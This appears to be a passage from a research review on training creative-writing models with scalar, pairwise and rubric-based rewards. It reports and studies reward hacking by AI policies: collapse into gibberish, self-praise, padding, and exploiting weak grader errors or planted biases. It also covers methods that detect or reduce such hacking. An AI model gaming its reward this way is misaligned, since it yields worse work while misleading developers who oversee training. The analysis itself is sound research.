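Jia and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model for comparison, using all of their roughly 200,000 preference pairs, including the 30,000 about writing. It was more accurate than the generative model on both of their writing tests (1,036 and 831 pairs). It was also more accurate on RewardBench, a public test covering chat, reasoning and safety.

| Reward model | Creative and cultural writing | Everyday messages and posts | RewardBench |
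|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.7% | 62.8% | 92.9% |
| Pairwise generative | 57.5% | 54.8% | 87.4% |
| Pairwise generative, majority of eight votes | 59.2% | 57.6% | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 46.8% | 84.2% |

The scalar model's leads of seven and eight points on writing are each more than three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Voting over eight runs of the generative model closed only a small part of the gap. Voting can cancel errors that vary between runs, so most of this model's disagreements with people must persist across runs.

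Each reward model then trained two policies. One started from Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been fine-tuned on examples of good writing, and the other from an in-house model that had. Training used GRPO with the scalar reward model and BRPO with the generative one.

| Policy | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar rewards | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, pairwise rewards (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
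| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar rewards | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, pairwise rewards (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Jia and colleagues report that the base model trained on scalar rewards began producing gibberish early in training. Its responses had an average length of 1,872, and the explanations in which it justified or praised them averaged 417. For Writing-Zero, the averages were 1,292 and 58. The paper doesn't give the unit. If the response lengths include the explanations, the explanations account for about three fifths of the difference between the two models.

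The fine-tuned policies show a milder form of the same tendency. One prompt asked for a farewell card to a cat after 15 years together. The policy trained on scalar rewards wrote four versions and a commentary on their design. Writing-R1 wrote one version and also added a commentary. Another prompt asked for a message that would comfort a heartbroken friend through food metaphors. Writing-R1 wrote the message and stopped, while the scalar-reward policy then analysed its metaphors.

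The policy that had collapsed into gibberish scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest of any model Jia and colleagues tested. So criteria written for each query didn't protect against this failure either. WritingBench's critic was trained on ordinary model responses, which probably included few examples of this kind of text. Jia and colleagues crossed out the score as potentially inflated. They don't say how many of the policy's responses to WritingBench's queries were unreadable, so readable ones may have contributed to the 8.87.

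WritingBench also ranked the fine-tuned policy with scalar rewards above Writing-R1, by 8.77 to 8.68, and the in-house test again reversed the order. The gibberish is a good reason to distrust WritingBench for the base models, but there is no comparable reason for the fine-tuned ones, and either test could be wrong.

### Why accuracy on old texts can mislead

A held-out test uses a fixed set of pairs, but training moves the policy towards texts the reward model overrates, even if the test contained few or none of them.

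Suppose a reward model always favours responses that end with a paragraph of self-praise, which people dislike. If only 3% of test pairs contain one response with such a paragraph and one without, the fault lowers accuracy by at most three points. During training, the policy occasionally writes such a paragraph, gets a higher reward, and writes more of them. Before long nearly every draft has one, even though the fault hardly affected the test score.

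A reward model with more errors could be safer if its errors don't follow a pattern the policy can learn. If it wrongly favours a story about a lighthouse in one pair and wrongly rejects one in the next, the policy can't raise its reward by writing about lighthouses. This might be why the generative model trained the better writer, but Jia and colleagues didn't compare the kinds of errors the two models made.

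Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what would happen if a reward were simply true quality plus independent noise. When both follow a normal distribution,

share of a rise in reward that is real = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, and half of any rise in reward is real improvement. That share falls to about 20% at 64.7% accuracy and about 5% at 57.5%. These figures are rough because some apparent errors in a real test are disagreements between readers. But if noise were the only problem, the scalar model would have trained the better writer, and training for higher reward would never have made the writing worse. The collapse into gibberish suggests that the scalar model's errors weren't independent noise, and that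 they became larger or more one-sided as the texts grew stranger.

### How far a policy can safely move

This failure is generally called overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. Gao and colleagues were the first of the researchers discussed here to measure it, using general instructions rather than creative writing. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs. With 90,000 of those pairs available for training, they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the large model's scores as the true reward.

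True quality first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those it started with. The constant α describes how much the reward model helps at first, and β describes how quickly its errors start to do damage. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to its starting value when d is 7.4. Reducing β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79, which occurs when d is 4.5. Larger reward models had a lower β, so a policy could train against them for longer and gain more.

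More preference data also led to higher true rewards and less overoptimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from that point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

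Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data are equally robust to overoptimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. This makes Writing-Zero's result more surprising, because its scalar model had about 20 times as many training pairs and was more accurate, so one would expect it to be more robust. But Gao and colleagues compared only scalar models, and the pattern may not extend to a model that writes a critique of two texts.

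Later work has mostly weakened the case that more accurate reward models are more useful. In a synthetic setting, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Equally accurate reward models could produce quite different policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies in tests of relevance, factuality and completeness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also argues that accuracy alone may not indicate how useful a reward model will be in training. None of the three papers used creative writing.

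Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

A writing policy can exploit its reward model and still improve. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI to generate long form text using only reinforcement learning* describes LongWriter-Zero, a policy that repeated or lightly rephrased passages to reach the required length. Explicit penalties caught obvious repetition but often missed paraphrases. The writing reward model also favoured certain keywords. Even so, LongWriter-Zero beat DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet in both automated tests and human reviews.

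The damage can also appear in something the reward doesn't cover well, where a writing-quality score can miss it. In *RLMR* (2025), GRPO with a reward model trained on human preferences raised a 32-billion-parameter model's writing quality from 6.14 to 7.05, while its score on one test of following instructions fell from 74.8% to 68.4%.

### Was it the reward model or the algorithm?

Jia and colleagues changed the reward model and the training algorithm together, so either change could explain the collapse. Under GRPO, one strange draft with an extremely high reward can dominate its group. In a group of 16 where the other 15 rewards are equal, the outlier gets an advantage of 3.87. Under BRPO it gets +1, the same as any other draft that beats the reference. BRPO also drops lopsided groups. These two features might have prevented the collapse even with the scalar reward model.

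An easy way to check this would have been to score each draft and the reference separately with the scalar model, then give the +1 to whichever scored higher. If the resulting policy had stayed readable, much of the result would be due to the algorithm. The reverse test keeps the algorithm the same and replaces separate scores with comparisons, but it requires more of them. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) shows one way to do it, by comparing every pair of drafts for a prompt and giving GRPO each draft's win rate as its reward.

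The starting point also mattered. Training with the scalar reward model raised the fine-tuned policy's in-house score from 3.31 to 3.69, above DeepSeek-R1's 3.20. The collapse happened only with the base model, so it isn't evidence that scalar reward models harm every model they train.

The difference in training data makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. The generative model might have matched the scalar model's accuracy with as many pairs and a full training run, in which case there would be no general trade-off between a reward model's accuracy and how well it trains a writer. The generative model also trained only on pairs to which the scalar model gave clearly different scores. These pairs may have taught it to ignore superficial differences, but nobody tested that.

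Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), much the same team, ran a better-controlled experiment in *Open Rubric System*. They trained the same starting policy on the same data with the same settings, changing only the reward. Across five public tests, the policy averaged 68.4 when trained with a scalar reward model, 69.4 when a language model with no extra training scored drafts one at a time against written criteria, and 71.3 when the language model compared drafts in pairs. This supports pairwise comparison, but none of the five tests grades creative writing. Almost three quarters of the 2.9-point gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model judges rather than writes. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the policy trained with the scalar reward model scored highest.

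In another experiment, on stories, the more accurate reward model trained the better writer. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a pairwise generative reward model partly on more than 4,000 story pairs judged by professional screenwriters. It agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a scalar model. They used Writing-Zero's random reference to turn the generative model's preferences into rewards. When they applied their training method with each reward model, human judges preferred the story from the writer trained with the generative model 62.7% of the time.

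The algorithm can't easily explain that result, but the scalar model's 54.1% accuracy on 500 pairs is less than two standard errors above guessing. It had learned almost nothing about screenwriters' preferences. Scalar models can do much better on stories, as the 78% on LitBench shows. So the experiment suggests that a fairly accurate reward model trains a better writer than a nearly useless one, which is compatible with Writing-Zero. A reward model has to predict people's choices to some extent, but being a few points more accurate doesn't guarantee that it will train a better writer.

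Wei and colleagues say they chose a pairwise judge partly because it resists verbosity, and they cite Writing-Zero among their motivations. Their choice therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### What the in-house test and the human readers add

The pairwise rewards do better on the in-house score in both comparisons, but that score comes from another scalar reward model. Jia and colleagues trained that model on human preferences between earlier responses to the same 211 test queries. They report a strong positive correlation between its scores and human judgments but give no figure.

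If one scalar model can detect the collapse, the scalar design can't be the only reason the other missed it. The evaluator had an important advantage because no policy had trained against it. A policy learns to exploit the weaknesses of the reward model that trains it, and a second model with different training data may not share those weaknesses, though it could share some. The evaluator gave the gibberish-prone policy 2.83, well above the original base model's 1.23. The higher score may be justified, since base models often fail to answer a request at all, or the evaluator may have rewarded some of the same bad habits.

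Human judges compared only the fine-tuned policies, on 166 prompts. They rated Writing-R1 better than the policy with scalar rewards 28 times, the same 120 times and worse 18 times. Ignoring the ties, as a sign test does, a fair coin flipped 46 times would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 18 about 18% of the time (p ≈ 0.18), so the result is compatible with no difference. If the true proportions matched these, the researchers would have needed about 590 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

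The same judges did detect a larger improvement when they compared Writing-R1 with the fine-tuned model it started from. They preferred Writing-R1 47 times and the fine-tuned model 13 times, a split that would almost never occur by chance. So training with pairwise rewards improved the writing, but the human evidence doesn't show that scalar rewards would have improved it less. Jia and colleagues report no human comparison between Writing-Zero and its unreadable counterpart. Readers would presumably have preferred Writing-Zero, but they might not have agreed with the evaluator about how much better it was.

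Voting during training didn't add much either. Jia and colleagues trained another version of Writing-Zero in which the reward model judged each comparison twice and a draft earned +1 only if it won both times. The in-house score rose from 3.84 to 3.86 and the WritingBench score from 8.29 to 8.35. Differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs.

### Why this doesn't settle preferences against rubrics

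Both reward models in Writing-Zero learned from human preferences, so the experiment doesn't compare a preference-trained model with a rubric grader. The generative model's criteria also change from pair to pair, so it may score two drafts of the same story by different standards.

A judge can be more accurate when it writes its criteria after comparing the two responses. In *Open Rubric System*, a judge that wrote its criteria from the request alone was right on 75.5% of a set of Chinese preference pairs covering many everyday tasks. The full system, which first identified how the two responses differed and then wrote criteria about those differences, was right on 82.3%. A fixed per-prompt rubric can't adapt in this way, though it holds every draft to the same standard.

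Written rules may still have helped Writing-Zero. The reward model's prompt includes a relevance standard, under which a response loses marks for unnecessary information, and that would include a paragraph praising the response. The scalar model had no such instruction. Writing-Zero's shorter explanations could therefore come from that rule, from comparing two texts at once, or from BRPO. Repeating the experiment without the relevance standard would show how much it contributed.

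## How do policies exploit rubric graders?

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better by writing things that the grader wrongly accepts, or by meeting the listed criteria and neglecting whatever the rubric leaves out. A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes, but it can't supply a missing criterion. Most of the evidence comes from answers to medical and scientific questions. Only one of the experiments below used a test dedicated to writing, and its policies hadn't trained on writing tasks.

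### A wrong mark or a missing criterion

A prompt might ask for a story about a man clearing out his late father's workshop, with the criterion "uses an object from the workshop as a symbol of the father". One draft contains the sentence "The old vice was a symbol of everything my father had been" and never mentions the vice again. A grader that marks the criterion as met is wrong, because the draft names a symbol but doesn't use one. If the grader often makes this error, the policy learns to announce symbols, which is much easier than developing them in the story.

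Another prompt asks for a story about a ferry captain's last crossing. The rubric requires a conflict between the captain and his daughter, details from three senses, a flashback and an ending at the dock. A draft has a quarrel that starts and finishes within one paragraph, a smell of diesel, gulls, a cold handrail, a memory of the first crossing, and an ending at the dock. The draft is dull, but it meets every criterion. The grader has applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric has no criterion for whether a reader would want to keep reading.

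A developer can tell these failures apart by giving the same draft and rubric to a stronger grader. That grader should reject the vice, but it would give the ferry story full marks again, and only a reader judging the story as a whole would object. Vague wording can make the failures harder to tell apart. The criterion "Uses an object as a symbol" arguably allows the vice, so the developer could either switch to a better grader or require that the object affect what the son does.

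### What a weak grader lets through

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) uses this kind of regrading to measure how much a policy exploits its grader. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, the grader was GPT-4o-mini in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more, in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

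The training grader is the proxy judge, which has to be cheap enough to run on every draft. The panel is a gold judge, a stronger grader that a developer can afford to use only for occasional checks. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% in both fields.

The researchers compared versions of the policy 25 updates apart and looked at the criteria that the proxy judge had newly credited:

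exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel rejected most of what the policy had apparently just learned to do. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Under GPT-4o-mini in medicine, the rate rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion.

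The level of the exploitation rate is hard to interpret. Some new credits are probably random changes in borderline verdicts, and their share would grow once real improvement slowed. The panel also makes errors. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, its members had a macro F1 of 79% to 81%, compared with 80% for GPT-OSS-120B, so when the two disagree, the panel may be the one that's wrong. GPT-4o-mini did worse, at 75% to 76%.

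Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, support the conclusion about the weak judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

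They also had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. The types apply to fiction too, although these examples are invented:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for a character flaw that causes her downfall. The story has a flaw and a downfall, but no connection between them.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The criterion asks the brothers to forgive each other. The grader infers this because they share a meal.
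- **Loose matches (29%).** The criterion asks for a narrator who turns out to be lying. The grader accepts a story in which someone else lies.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and throughout training. The policy mostly produced more of the same kinds of errors rather than new ones.

A medical answer should state an important warning outright, but a story may be better if readers have to infer from a meal that one character has forgiven another. A grader that credits only what the text states would push the policy towards writing characters who explain their feelings.

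Checking every version of a policy with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge, the gap stopped narrowing or began to widen mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the proxy score kept rising. However, the measure can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, since a policy that perfectly follows a bad rubric would also close the gap.

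### Right marks, worse answers

The panel also compared the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% without them. On 304 of 432 prompts (70%), the majority vote favored the trained policy with the rubrics and the original model without them.

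The judges also scored five qualities and gave an overall mark without using the rubrics, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall mark fell by 1.02 points.

These judges did have some criteria, since their instructions named conciseness and relevance as qualities to score and told them to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. With other instructions, they might have preferred the original model less strongly, and the researchers didn't ask people to compare the answers. But the drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss than the drop in conciseness, because judgments of conciseness depend partly on taste.

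The answers may have gotten worse because of what the rubrics rewarded. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or required a fault to be absent. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

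With those weights, the improvement on presence criteria adds about 13 points out of 100 to the reward, and the decline on the others subtracts less than 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every criterion about truth and faults, it would have lost only about 4 points.

A rubric that mostly lists things to include favours long text because an extra paragraph can earn credit but rarely loses any. For an essay about a street market, nine criteria might reward content such as the market's history, a vendor's voice and the smell of the food, while a tenth rewards concision. If each is worth 0.1, a paragraph about the market's history gains 0.1 and doesn't affect the credit for the food. The grader may then fail the essay on concision, but this lowers the score by only 0.1, no matter how much more padding the policy adds.

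The same rubric favours dense text. A sentence that mentions the history, the vendor and the food can earn three credits without developing any of them. In the medical runs, answers grew to 2.8 times their original length with GPT-OSS-120B as the proxy judge and 4.1 times with GPT-4o-mini. They also contained more claims, including more false ones. But this evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't train another policy on rubrics that gave faults more weight.

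The 90% figure may not apply to writing rubrics. Presence criteria carry 76% of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics, and graders that score prose from 1 to 10 can lower several scores for padding. But "has a turn in the plot" and "uses concrete imagery" are also presence criteria, and under pass/fail grading a policy could satisfy both with a clumsy twist and a list of objects.

### Which biases does a policy find first?

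In ordinary training, it's hard to trace an odd habit to a single bias in the grader, because graders have many. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that plants one known bias at a time. The reward is

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the answer contains the planted feature

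Answers earn a bonus if they contain a certain feature, which is a set of particular words, a blessing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. One judge gives the rubric score and another looks for the feature. The researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus. They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

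They trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and on health questions. The table also shows how often the untrained model produced each feature when asked.

| Planted bias | Onset, instructions | Onset, health | Success when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 | 100% |
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | Step 68 | 99% |
| Particular format | Step 301 | Not exploited | 66% |
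| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 | 95% |

The policy found blessing phrases first in the health runs but never exploited them in the instruction runs. It found particular words fairly early in both. Wang and colleagues explain the timing by each feature's odds ratio during the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. In the health runs, the ratio was 1.02 for blessing phrases, 0.91 for particular words and 0.57 for self-praise.

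A ratio near 1 means the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, so training for better answers didn't suppress it. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the bonus had to outweigh a lower rubric score. Frequency probably matters too, because GRPO can't reinforce a phrase that appears in none of the drafts. This may be why the policy never exploited two of the biases. Six successful runs of one small model aren't enough to separate these explanations cleanly.

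By the same reasoning, a policy would learn early to exploit a story grader that over-rewards similes, since good drafts already contain some. A grader that rewards stories for including praise of themselves might seem safe for hundreds of steps, because drafts rarely include it at first.

Once the policy had found them, features that were harder to produce seemed to spread more slowly. Most features became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps, but the format spread slowly. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Particular words were the easiest bias to exploit overall, because the policy found them early in both settings and could always produce them.

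Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on WritingBench, where the original model scored 4.5. Training on instructions lowered the score to 4.4 without a planted bias and to 3.9 or 4.0 with one. Training on health questions lowered it to 4.1 without a bias, 4.0 with a bias towards particular words or blessing phrases, and 3.3 with a bias towards self-praise. So a habit learned on health questions can also damage writing. However, WritingBench doesn't detect such damage reliably, since the unreadable text in the *Writing-Zero* experiments received its highest score. A bonus of 0.5 is also cruder than most real biases.

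The researchers also built a language-model agent that looks for the onset of exploitation in the drafts and total rewards, without seeing the bonus separately. Across the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps from the reference step. Simpler monitors that read each step on its own missed three of the six cases. A developer training a story writer can similarly compare early and late drafts, because a sentimental ending may only look like a problem when it appears in every story.

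### Scoring different criteria at each step

A policy can repeat a trick that satisfies a fixed criterion and earn the same credit every time. If many prompts share a criterion such as "is well organised", the policy can earn credit for it on all of them by opening each answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. The grader scores all drafts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

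Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies a draft's average lead over its group by 1 − f. Rescaling removes that factor, so the main effect is noise:

variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion

For example, draft A leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and draft B leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for A and 1 for B. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from a draft that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

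Their experiments also cover medicine and science. They used GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both judges scored answers to prompts outside the training set. For an 8-billion-parameter medical policy trained without dropout, the gold score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges wouldn't explain this, because the two scores would then have risen and fallen together. The gold judge could still make errors that change as the answers change.

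| Training of the 8B policy | Medicine, best gold score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best gold score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the damage but didn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy's gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given 67.5%, above the 57.4% that the best dropout run averaged later. Dropout therefore helps most when a developer can't run the gold checks needed to find the peak.

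Smaller models gained less consistently, from nothing to 5.3 points, and the better dropout rate varied. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so that reward disappears half the time. This improved the gold score further in both fields and at all three model sizes.

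Dropout would be harder to use with a short writing rubric. It always keeps at least three criteria, so it could remove at most two of the five in a WritingBench rubric. It also can't add criteria, so the dull ferry story would still get full marks on those that remained.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different team, look for missing and vague criteria before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for each prompt:

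1. A language model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The grader checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, and the repaired one also checks the continent. For the workshop story, the attacking model might write the draft with the vice, and the repaired rubric might require the object to affect the plot.

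Average accuracy at picking the preferred answer across nine general test sets was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% with the best rival method. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the improvement didn't come from making the rubrics much longer. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the model described possible defects without writing out a bad answer.

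None of the nine sets is dedicated to creative writing. On the two chat sets, which are the closest to it, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.5% and from 74.7% to 78.7%. Rubric-ARM, whose rubric writer learned from preference pairs, scored 68.1% and 78.3% on the same sets. So on chat, rubrics learned from preferences were about as accurate as those from repeated attacks. The two systems used different language models to write their rubrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either method.

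Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real chatbot queries. They tested the policies on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to general instructions. Training with repaired rubrics instead of unrepaired ones raised the win rate from 18.2% to 24.3% for the weakest policy, from 30.2% to 33.6% for the next and from 41.7% to 42.4% for the strongest. The length adjustment makes padding an unlikely explanation for these gains, but the researchers describe them as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They don't report proxy and gold scores over the course of training.

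RubricArmor may have trouble with the ferry story. A judge might agree that it's dull, but the repair model would still have to turn dullness into a criterion the grader can check. "Is interesting" is too vague, while "has an unexpected event" would let the policy pass by adding a shipwreck to an otherwise dull story.

### Adding criteria as the drafts change

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) presents OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria during training based on the policy's answers, whereas an attacking model has to guess what the policy will do. The method pairs answers from the current policy with answers from either the starting model or the policy at the previous step. A language model looks for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. Eight comparisons per prompt produce about eight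 new criteria after duplicates are removed.

Comparing the policy's answer with one from the starting model can reveal habits that develop only during training, such as self-praise. Sentences like "The following advice is the most relevant" are easy to spot when only the policy's answer contains them.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can distort an update:

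error in the update ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

Here G measures the typical size of the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities. The limit falls as the rubric gains criteria that belong in it. A mistaken criterion doesn't reduce the missing weight, and it adds an error that the formula doesn't include.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics and tested it on AlpacaEval:

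| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but adjusting for length erased the whole gain, so careful human authorship doesn't stop a rubric from rewarding length. When the reward was a language model's overall rating of each answer, with no rubric, the win rate also rose, to 42.2%, but the length-adjusted rate fell to 26.9%.

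OnlineRubrics improved the adjusted rate by 2 to 4 points over the human-written rubrics alone. Adding the same fixed requirements to every prompt produced most of that gain, although OnlineRubrics did better on Arena-Hard, another general test, with a win rate of up to 56.5% compared with 53.8%. OnlineRubrics also did better in a separate experiment on expert science questions, but Rezaei and colleagues report no separate results for creative writing. In fiction, much would depend on the biases of the model that compares the drafts, since a bias toward tidy endings would lead it to write criteria that reward them.

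### Is a preference-trained model harder to exploit?

These five projects show how differently a developer would repair each kind of grader. They can't show which kind resists exploitation better, because none of them trained a policy against a scalar reward model.

If a rubric grader scores the workshop story too highly, the developer can read the marks, see that the grader credited the vice as a symbol, and rewrite that criterion before the next training run. Shan and Shao count this readability and control among the main reasons to use rubrics. They also describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed version of the criteria, a problem Rubric Dropout tries to reduce.

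With a scalar model, the developer would have to guess the cause, remove the suspect sentence and score the story again. Simple faults can sometimes be fixed with additions such as a length penalty or a filter for self-praise. Otherwise the developer usually has to collect preference pairs that expose the fault and retrain the model, which may also change scores that were fine.

New preference data can teach a scalar reward model a distinction that nobody knows how to write down. If readers consistently choose a lively ferry story over a dull one, the model may learn to predict their choices without anyone defining dullness.

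Policies don't normally see the rubric during training, but seeing it would help them score higher. In the medical experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the panel gave the original model's answers an average of 0.75 out of 1 when the model's prompt included the criteria. No version of the policy scored as high without them, even after training. Publishing a rubric, or reusing a few stock criteria across thousands of prompts, makes it easier for a policy to learn what the grader rewards. Hiding the standard inside a scalar model isn't a reliable defence, since the policy in *Writing-Zero* learned to praise its own work without any checklist to follow.

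## What happens when writing models are trained on rubrics or on both signals?

Both people and other language models judged that small language models wrote better after training on rubric rewards. People also preferred stories from a larger model trained with a reward model learned from preferences. But in none of the comparisons below did people judge the same policy trained once on a writing preference model and once on per-prompt rubrics. Neither the two rubric projects nor the preference project included the other type of reward as a baseline. They also used different policies, prompts and tests, so their scores can't show which reward is better.

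### A writer that reads its own rubric

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on about 19,000 writing requests, each with its own rubric. The larger Qwen3-32B wrote every rubric in three steps:

1. It proposes 15 to 20 qualities to assess, at least half of them specific to the request.
2. It merges the ones that overlap and keeps five to eight.
3. For each of these, it describes five to eight levels of performance. A level covers two points, so the maximum mark is between 10 and 16.

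Zhao and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, so their policy has the criteria before it starts writing. Qwen3-32B then scores the draft against the same rubric. For new requests, a small model called RubricGen-4B, trained on the 19,000 rubrics, writes the criteria, and the user supplies only the request. The reward is

reward = sum of the marks ÷ sum of the maximum marks

This formula weights criteria by their maximum marks, so a criterion with eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as one with five. In a eulogy, getting the dates right could outweigh warmth merely because Qwen3-32B described more levels for it.

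If the scoring call fails or returns no valid marks, the draft gets a reward of 0.4. Zhao and colleagues intend this as error handling, but the training algorithm treats it like any other reward. If seven drafts in a group of eight score 0.8 and scoring fails on an equally good eighth, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6, so the update strongly discourages it. If the other seven had scored 0.3, the unscored draft would have had the highest reward in the group. Leaving unscored drafts out of the group would avoid both errors.

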